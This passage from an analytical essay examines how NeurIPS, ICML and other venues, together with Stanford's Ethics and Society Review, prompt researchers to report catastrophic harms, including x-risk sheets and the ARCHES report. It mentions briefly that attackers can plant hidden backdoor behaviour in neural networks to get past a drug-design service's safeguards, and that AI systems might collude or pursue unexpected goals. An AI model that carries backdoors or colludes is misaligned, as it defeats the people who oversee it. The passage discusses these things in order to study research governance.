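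FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, has been more direct with its reviewers than NeurIPS. It includes "warfare" and "dangerous materials and practices" among the matters that may need further ethical consideration (FAccT, 2026), which suggests that a conference can address bias and privacy without neglecting weapons.

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS can advise on papers but can't reject them. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) reserves rejection for gross violations of the Code, and reports that authors whose papers were rejected on these grounds in the past received guidance and an invitation to resubmit. In 2021 anyone could read the ethics reviews of every accepted paper, but authors now choose whether to publish them, which makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether reviewers raise catastrophic harm.

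### How the wording changed

The checklist wording has changed several times. NeurIPS (2022) kept the 2021 question but gave authors more demanding guidance than today's. The 2023 version, which Hullman quotes, began with a new condition.

| Year | Wording for authors |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Asks whether authors discussed "any potential negative societal impacts"; examples include disinformation, surveillance and the environment |
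| 2022 | Same question; authors should report a direct path to harm "even if it's not specific to your work" |
| 2023 | Question begins "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper" |
| 2026 | Template asks about positive and negative impacts; separate question on safeguards |

Two points in the 2022 guidance are missing from the 2026 version: that "being foundational does not imply that research has no societal impacts", and that authors should report a direct path to harm even if other papers share it. Losing the second matters more for catastrophic risk, because authors often leave out harms common to a whole subfield. The exemption for generic training algorithms was already in the 2022 guidance.

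NeurIPS also no longer gives environmental impact as an example or asks authors to pay special attention to vulnerable communities. It now tells authors who find a harm that they "could" discuss ways to reduce it, instead of the "should" it used in 2022. The cuts affected guidance on ordinary harms as well as severe ones, so a wish for shorter guidance may explain them better than a view of catastrophic risk. NeurIPS does not seem to have published its reasons.

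The 2026 wording differs between the checklist template and the NeurIPS website. In April 2026, the web page of checklist guidelines still had the 2023 question, which asks only about negative impacts and only "if appropriate". The template's version probably has more influence because authors fill it in.

The more explicit references to injury have always been in documents separate from the checklist. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, describe the first ethics guidelines, which asked whether a method might "directly facilitate injury of living beings" or cause serious environmental damage. Authors were also expected to "see the big picture". This is good advice for anyone thinking about catastrophic risk, but it is hard to reconcile with a checklist that excuses the makers of generic methods.

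Three papers from 2026 illustrate the range of answers. The team behind the theory paper on compression and generalisation gave an answer close to "not applicable", which is what the guidance invites. The team that studied looped language models went beyond the guidance by discussing the harms of the wider research, and the team that trained language model agents named a misuse. These three examples can't show how common each kind of answer is.

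### ICML's stock sentence

ICML, another leading machine learning conference, moved in the opposite direction from NeurIPS. In 2023 it based its paper guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist and gave disinformation, privacy and fairness as examples of negative impacts. By 2024 it required an impact statement. Its 2026 call for papers requires the statement as a separate section at the end of each paper, outside the page limit, and describes it in almost the same words NeurIPS used in 2020.

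Authors don't need to write much if the impacts of their work are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". They can copy a statement that their work has many potential societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Hullman joked that this sounds as if the authors think their work is hugely important to society but have run out of space.

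The sentence is more accurate than the one NeurIPS supplied in 2020, which denied any foreseeable consequence, because a better training method probably has many. But a reader can't tell whether the authors considered a dangerous use and judged it too familiar to mention, or never thought about consequences at all.

ICML's exemption also reverses the threshold that Hecht and colleagues proposed in 2018. They treated media coverage of a danger as a reason to write about it, but under ICML's exemption, authors can write nothing about a danger because it is well known. Catastrophic risk from AI has been widely discussed since 2023, so an author who might have left it out in 2020 because it seemed eccentric might now leave it out because it is familiar.

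ICML's *Research Ethics* does give weapons as an example of an application that calls for a thoughtful discussion of risks. It also excuses authors from fully discussing risks that would arise only if someone used a general-purpose method in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". Many researchers would describe most catastrophic risks in those terms. ICML does give authors one reason not to copy the sentence carelessly: ethics reviewers will see it if someone later flags the paper.

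Nobody seems to have published a count of how many ICML authors use the stock sentence. A program could easily search every paper for it, though papers that changed the wording would need checking by hand. The result would be comparable with the 10% of authors who opted out at NeurIPS in 2020.

### Evidence from other fields

NeurIPS's choice of questions has influenced other conferences. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews research on language processing, largely based its *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist.

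*Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) collects ethics statements from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, and sorts them by type of concern. It describes an earlier study in which Benotti and Blackburn classified 90 statements from 2021 by whether they mentioned benefits, harms and effects on marginalised groups. Those categories don't distinguish minor harms, such as a mistranslation, from catastrophic ones, such as a war. No later study of ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS or ACL papers appears to have counted mentions of catastrophic risk.

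The most detailed recent counts come from AI music. In *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) examined the 133 papers from the 2024 conference of ISMIR, a society for research on music and computing. ISMIR offered authors an optional extra page for ethics. Only 37 papers (28%) used it, and six of those pages contained only a statement that a review board had approved the project. Two more did not discuss the ethics of the paper's own work, leaving 29 papers (22% of the total) that did.

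Copyright infringement came up in 13 of the 29 statements, loss of work in eight, general bias and cultural appropriation in seven each, and climate impact and privacy in three each. None of the harms named is catastrophic, as one would expect of research on music. Copyright came up far more often than privacy, although NeurIPS lists privacy among the harms in question 10 and doesn't list copyright. Authors evidently raise harms that people in their field are already arguing about, even when the conference hasn't listed them.

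Barnett and colleagues also looked at 25 prominent papers on generating music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Only 13 contained an ethics statement, and only two of those statements discussed copyright infringement. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of mentioning it. This pattern would support the idea that authors avoid discussing harms that could embarrass an employer, but the numbers are small. If both groups of statements were equally likely to discuss copyright, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about one time in 15.

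Barnett and colleagues criticise NeurIPS for reducing broader impact to part of a "long and tedious checklist" that readers never see. As of 2026, readers can see the checklist because NeurIPS publishes it with each accepted paper, though few may reach the last pages, where it appears.

### Do examples steer authors?

An author who is unsure what to write can find the listed example closest to the paper, write a sentence about it and stop. The list reminds the author of harms they would have forgotten, but it also ends the search before they reach harms that aren't on it. A list also indicates what reviewers will consider normal. NeurIPS gives surveillance as an example but not human extinction, so an author who writes about extinction has no conference example to point to.

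NIME, a second music conference studied by Barnett and colleagues, fits this account. It covers new musical instruments and interfaces, and it requires an ethics statement, suggesting contents such as funding, conflicts of interest, participants' consent and animal welfare. Of 50 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned AI, 49 complied. Many of the statements were a single paragraph that followed the conference's wording, and few went beyond funding and how the researchers had recruited people. These authors may have considered fewer issues because of the list, but some might have written nothing without it.

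There is also evidence that lists have limited influence. Many 2020 NeurIPS statements discussed privacy, although the template didn't mention it. Authors wrote about deepfakes in 2021, when NeurIPS had begun to give disinformation as an example, but they had also done so in 2020. The chairs may have chosen their examples from what researchers were already writing about.

Nobody seems to have tested this with an experiment. NeurIPS would be well placed to do so, since its chairs already run randomised trials of the review process each year. They could show half of all authors the present list and the other half a list that also includes weapons capable of mass killing. Suppose the addition raised the share of papers that mention such weapons from 1% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance, each group would need about

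$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.01\times0.99+0.03\times0.97)}{(0.03-0.01)^2} \approx 760$$

papers. The conference received 9,122 submissions as long ago as 2021, so it would have more than enough.

Researchers could get a rougher answer from existing papers. NeurIPS included environmental impact in its list of examples in 2022 but not in 2026, and included fairness in both years. If the examples influence what authors write about, mentions of the environment should have fallen relative to mentions of fairness. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because the Code of Ethics still covers the environment and the electricity use of data centres has been in the news.

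## Proposals for making authors consider catastrophic harm

NeurIPS has never directly asked authors whether their work could contribute to a catastrophe. Other researchers have written questions that come much closer to asking this, and Stanford University has tried asking about harm before it funds a project. A direct question may help an author who never thought of catastrophe, and expert advice may help one who saw a danger but couldn't assess it. Neither will help much with an author who thinks the danger is imaginary.

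### The x-risk sheet

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) contains the most direct questions, in a 15-item questionnaire called an x-risk sheet ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). A year earlier, Hendrycks had toned down the discussion of existential risk in another paper to avoid alienating readers.

Researchers answer seven of the items in writing and tick boxes for the other eight. The paper's appendix includes five completed sheets. One is for *Outlier Exposure*, an earlier paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich. *Outlier Exposure* trains anomaly detectors on many varied examples of unusual data, which makes them better at spotting kinds of anomaly they have never seen. The table gives the main written items, with the answers shortened.

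| Item | Answer for *Outlier Exposure* |
|---|---|
| 1. How the work reduces existential risk | Operators can cheaply spot misuse and unfamiliar problems before they spread |
| 2. Dangers it affects directly | Unexpected goals in AI systems, AI systems that collude, malicious use |
| 3. Contributing factors it affects | Monitoring, audits, incident reports, the study of near misses |
| 4. A scenario in which it prevents "sudden, large-scale loss of life" | Weapons of mass harm become easy to obtain, and a detector flags suspicious behaviour in time |
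| 9. Why it improves safety more than general capabilities | Anomaly detection mostly doesn't affect general capabilities |
| 10. How it could hasten general capabilities or existential risk | Totalitarian governments could use it to entrench themselves, and it might lead to better training methods |

Items 5 to 8 are about whether the safety benefit would last. For instance, researchers tick item 8 if the method makes a system less capable or less profitable, because companies under competitive pressure might then not use it. Items 11 to 14 are signs that the work also makes AI more capable in general. Researchers can write about their doubts under item 15.

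The answer to item 4 describes how the method would help, so readers can dispute it. For example, they might object that a secret weapons programme would produce no data for the detector to examine. Few of the 2020 impact statements were specific enough to dispute in this way.

Four of the five completed sheets mention catastrophe or large-scale harm. One, about hidden behaviour that attackers plant in a neural network, describes an attacker who gets past the safeguards of a drug design service and uses it to design biological weapons. None of the five alignment statements from NeurIPS 2020 described anything comparable. This suggests that the wording of the question matters, but Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote both the questions and the answers. Researchers who had not designed the sheet might write much less.

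### A sheet for a faster optimiser

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the sheet for research meant to reduce risk. Most papers at NeurIPS have other aims, such as making a model more accurate or cheaper to train.

Suppose the inventor of a faster optimiser filled it in. The inventor would leave items 1 to 3 empty, because the work isn't intended to reduce existential risk. Item 4 allows research that wouldn't save lives on a large scale to be defended by describing a future in which it would be "highly beneficial", so the inventor could write about faster medical research. The inventor would tick item 12, since its list of general goals includes both "efficiency" and "optimization". Only item 10 would require the inventor to describe a way of making things worse.

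That one answer would still improve on the 2020 template, which let authors opt out if their methods were very general. The sheet instead treats generality as a reason to tick a box. But authors can avoid item 10 too. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves answered it with "N/A" for a mathematical paper on why AI systems may tend to seek power.

A version for ordinary papers could reverse item 4 and ask for a scenario in which the research direction contributes to large-scale loss of life. This would help authors who overlooked the subject, and it might also help those who feared looking eccentric, because answering a question on a form is less conspicuous than raising extinction unprompted. An author who thought such scenarios far-fetched could say so, and readers would at least know why the paper described none.

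### Any paper can tell a story

An obvious objection to the sheet is that almost any research team could explain how its paper reduces existential risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves point out that training a model on a large general dataset first makes it more robust as well as more accurate, and that an agent that understands the world better may cause fewer accidents. A team whose only aim was a more capable model could use either point to complete the first half of the sheet.

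Item 3 makes this especially easy. Four of the five completed sheets say the paper improves "safety culture", meaning developers' attitudes to safety, and no reader could check that. Hendrycks and Mazeika include such indirect effects because complex systems often fail through many interacting causes, so requiring a direct link between a paper and a particular failure would exclude useful work. The same reasoning applies to harm, although they don't develop it that way, and it counts against the "direct path" test in NeurIPS's current checklist guidance.

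They answer the objection by asking researchers to report both how much a method improves a safety measure and how much it improves general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. If a detector gets better only because the underlying network has become more accurate, the paper hasn't made AI safer than it would have become anyway. Training on human preferences, the technique in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation paper, is a mixed case by this standard because people prefer more capable models.

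The measurements make it harder to present ordinary progress as safety work. They can't show that a detector would ever find a hidden weapon, so the scenario in item 4 remains speculative. The blank sheet includes a warning that individual answers "do not decisively imply relevance or irrelevance to existential risk reduction". This is sensible, but the sheet has no rule for combining the 15 answers, so two readers could draw opposite conclusions from it.

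The stories told in x-risk sheets are flexible. *Outlier Exposure* has a fairly persuasive sheet, but Dietterich, who co-wrote the paper, has since complained that a survey of AI researchers promoted the idea of an existential threat.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also published a template that authors can paste into their papers. Its fixed headings would make it easy to search for papers that used it.

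### Assessing a research direction

Another approach is to assess a whole line of research at once. Critch and Krueger (2020) did this for 29 research directions that might help humanity survive advanced AI. In their report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, dated six days after the NeurIPS paper deadline, they discussed the possible harmful side effects of each direction. They write that the report would have been "a very empty document" if they had included only directions without such side effects.

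The first direction is transparency, or methods for inspecting how an AI system works. Developers could use these methods to detect dangerous systems before releasing them. But engineers could also use them to build more complex systems than they otherwise could. If the methods then failed on the most powerful systems, people would have developed dangerous technology sooner, with no way to check it.

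The third direction is formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. As a side effect, developers who have every test in advance may fix only what the tests cover. Critch and Krueger recommend always keeping some tests back when the stakes are very high. Thinking about side effects led them to a practical precaution that a paper's authors could adopt.

Assessing a research direction instead of a single paper removes several excuses for ignoring catastrophic harm. Critch and Krueger say that the AI systems of 2020 posed no existential risk, so an author asked about the immediate effects of one paper could honestly have reported no such risk. Someone assessing a direction has to consider what happens if it succeeds. They also can't dismiss the risk by arguing that one paper's marginal contribution is tiny, because the assessment covers all the contributions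 together.

It could also be a better use of time. If 200 teams in one subfield each spend two hours on an impact statement, that is 400 hours, or ten working weeks for one specialist. The specialist could read the relevant research and consult people outside computer science, which a team can't do in two hours.

The drawback is that an assessment of a research direction doesn't settle what a particular paper's authors should do. Some papers on transparency, but not all, will make dangerous systems easier to build. Somebody would also have to keep the assessment up to date. Critch and Krueger covered 29 directions voluntarily, but they left out most research aimed purely at making AI more capable, and they describe their method as "very far from maturity".

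They also suggest why there was so little technical writing on existential risk in 2020. One reason is that the idea first became popular through science fiction, and sensational media coverage deterred some academics. Another is that researchers explain safety work with smaller, present-day problems because these are more concrete. This second reason is an innocent explanation for the clickbait example in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, and it fits the other alignment statements. If it is right, a form that explicitly asks about larger harms should change what such authors write.

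### Borrowing someone else's expertise

Hullman suggested in 2024 that authors discuss impacts alongside related work and cite existing critical research. Authors could then use assessments like Critch and Krueger's. For example, a team working on transparency could cite their warning and explain whether it applies to its method.

Hullman had other problems in mind besides lack of training. Authors have little incentive to criticise their own papers, and critics are freer to do so. The standards for impact statements are also obscure, but authors already know how reviewers treat a missing citation. For catastrophic risk, citing a warning could also help because the author doesn't have to defend it alone.

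Hullman also hoped that authors would notice problems earlier, since related work is often one of the first sections they write. But Hullman doubted that this would make much difference in many cases, because authors have usually chosen the project by then.

The commenter who expected authors to copy one another's references also thought they would keep citing the same papers after better ones appeared. Outdated citations are a particular problem for catastrophic risk because AI has advanced so quickly. An author who relied on a 2020 assessment could miss any harms that today's systems have made possible.

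Hullman thinks an experiment could test whether authors write better impact statements as part of related work than in a separate section. A commenter on the post proposed exempting a random half of NeurIPS papers from the requirement and checking a year later whether the exempt papers' effects seemed worse than the others'. The first experiment is feasible, but the second would almost certainly be too short to detect any effect on rare disasters.

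Prunkl and colleagues proposed that conferences involve outside specialists in reviewing the statements and that authors be able to consult a pool of ethics experts. These measures would help people who found the task too difficult. To reward effort, the group also suggested awarding prizes for good statements and encouraging authors to cite such statements, as citations matter to researchers' careers. A prize might persuade some authors to spend more than two hours on a statement, but whether they discussed catastrophic risks would depend on what the judges considered too speculative.

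They called all these suggestions tentative and did not test them. Only one, reducing the reputational and legal consequences of naming a risk, is aimed directly at authors who keep quiet out of fear.

### Review before funding

Stanford has already tried its Ethics and Society Review (ESR). According to the university's *Ethics & Society Review* page, participating programmes release a grant only after the researchers have completed the review. Reviewers can therefore influence a project while it can still change, and the requirement reaches researchers who would not volunteer for an ethics discussion.

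*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year. Applicants wrote at least a page on risks to society, to groups within it and to the world. They also had to explain how they would reduce each risk. The organisers added this requirement because early applicants tended to name a problem and then argue that it was unlikely, as some NeurIPS authors did. At least two academics from different fields read each statement, and the panel could ask for changes or, as a last resort, recommend that the programme refuse the grant.

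The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked for further responses on all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, and eventually supported every project. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, panel members raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

In a survey of the seed projects, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced the design of their research. The sample was small, so the true figure could be from 37% to 77%. There was no comparison group, and some researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Interviewers asked 16 of the grant holders what had actually changed. Only four could name specific changes, although six others were at an early stage and expected some. One team considered rebuilding its whole project around privacy.

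Late review seems to change research less often. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied papers that received an ethics flag at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, and were then rejected or withdrawn. They found 446 later versions of these papers. In 217, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed how they wrote about it. They had changed the methods or procedures in question in only 76 (17%).

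The 17% isn't directly comparable with Stanford's 58%, because it comes from comparing documents, whereas the 58% is what researchers said about themselves. The four out of 16 interviewees, or 25%, are a closer comparison. Nishi and colleagues also acknowledge that they would have missed anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag. So reviewing earlier is probably better, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

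They also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection. They recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. This would make it harder to keep resubmitting a paper until its reviewers overlook a danger, but it only works if someone has already noticed the danger.

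### Did early review bring up catastrophe?

Bernstein and colleagues sorted the risks in the 35 seed proposals into 14 themes, and none was about catastrophe. The nearest was "dual use", which covers misuse by governments or criminals. It appeared in ten of the researchers' statements and eight of the panel's responses. As with the themes in the NeurIPS studies, individual entries might still have concerned very severe harm. But requiring applicants to consider the whole world before starting work was not enough to make catastrophe a common topic.

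The panel challenged a common excuse from a team developing software to analyse satellite images. The team argued that authoritarian states already had the resources to build such systems, so its project added little risk of mass surveillance. Panel members replied that this assumed other data would be more attractive to those states, but they let the project proceed without requiring an answer.

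By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI told the US National Science Foundation in a letter that deliberate misuse had come up in 61% of the ESR's projects (Stanford HAI, 2024). The share in the first year was between 29% and 51%, depending on how often researchers and panel members had both raised it about the same project. Generative AI may have made misuse a more obvious concern, and the organisers had also added examples of common risks to the instructions.

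One case from the letter is directly relevant to mass casualties. A team wanted to build software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised from the examples in the instructions that someone could use it to find poisons. The researchers promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor what people did with it. The panel thought such a tool would attract malicious users and encouraged the team to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the panel for further help. The ESR then began to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

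The NeurIPS team that warned about chemical and biological weapons in 2021 faced a similar problem, but its paper was finished and it had little left to decide except how to release its code. The Stanford team could still change its tool. This is a single success, which Stanford HAI chose to publicise. The software also had a direct link to poisons, so examples like this would probably help the inventor of an optimiser much less.

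One engineer who was interviewed did not accept that speculative harms should hold up a grant. The engineer said a panel should stop a project if it could show that people were being harmed, but that with worries about what something might become, "you have to have faith". By that standard, no panel could stop a project because of a catastrophe that had not yet happened.

A faculty panel is also too expensive for the thousands of papers at a large conference. Language models could do part of its work cheaply, for example by listing ways to misuse a method. A fair test would use old papers with known consequences, and count both the harms the model identified and its false alarms. The model's training data would have to predate those consequences, since otherwise it might reproduce them from that data. Even then, the test would mostly measure how well the model predicts ordinary harms, because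 there are hardly any past catastrophes from machine learning to check it against.

The National Science Foundation could extend early review well beyond one university. According to NSF's *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024), a 2022 law directs the foundation to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when it assesses grant proposals. In its letter, Stanford HAI recommends adding potential harms to the section where applicants already describe benefits, and recruiting reviewers who can judge those harms.

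According to the text of the law on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, the foundation must also encourage grant holders to update their account of risks in their annual reports. These updates could catch dangers that only become visible as a project develops, whereas NeurIPS authors never had to return to their statements. But the law's provision for research on reducing risks covers only "foreseeable risks to society", and in 2020 NeurIPS authors could use the word "foreseeable" to explain why they had nothing to report.
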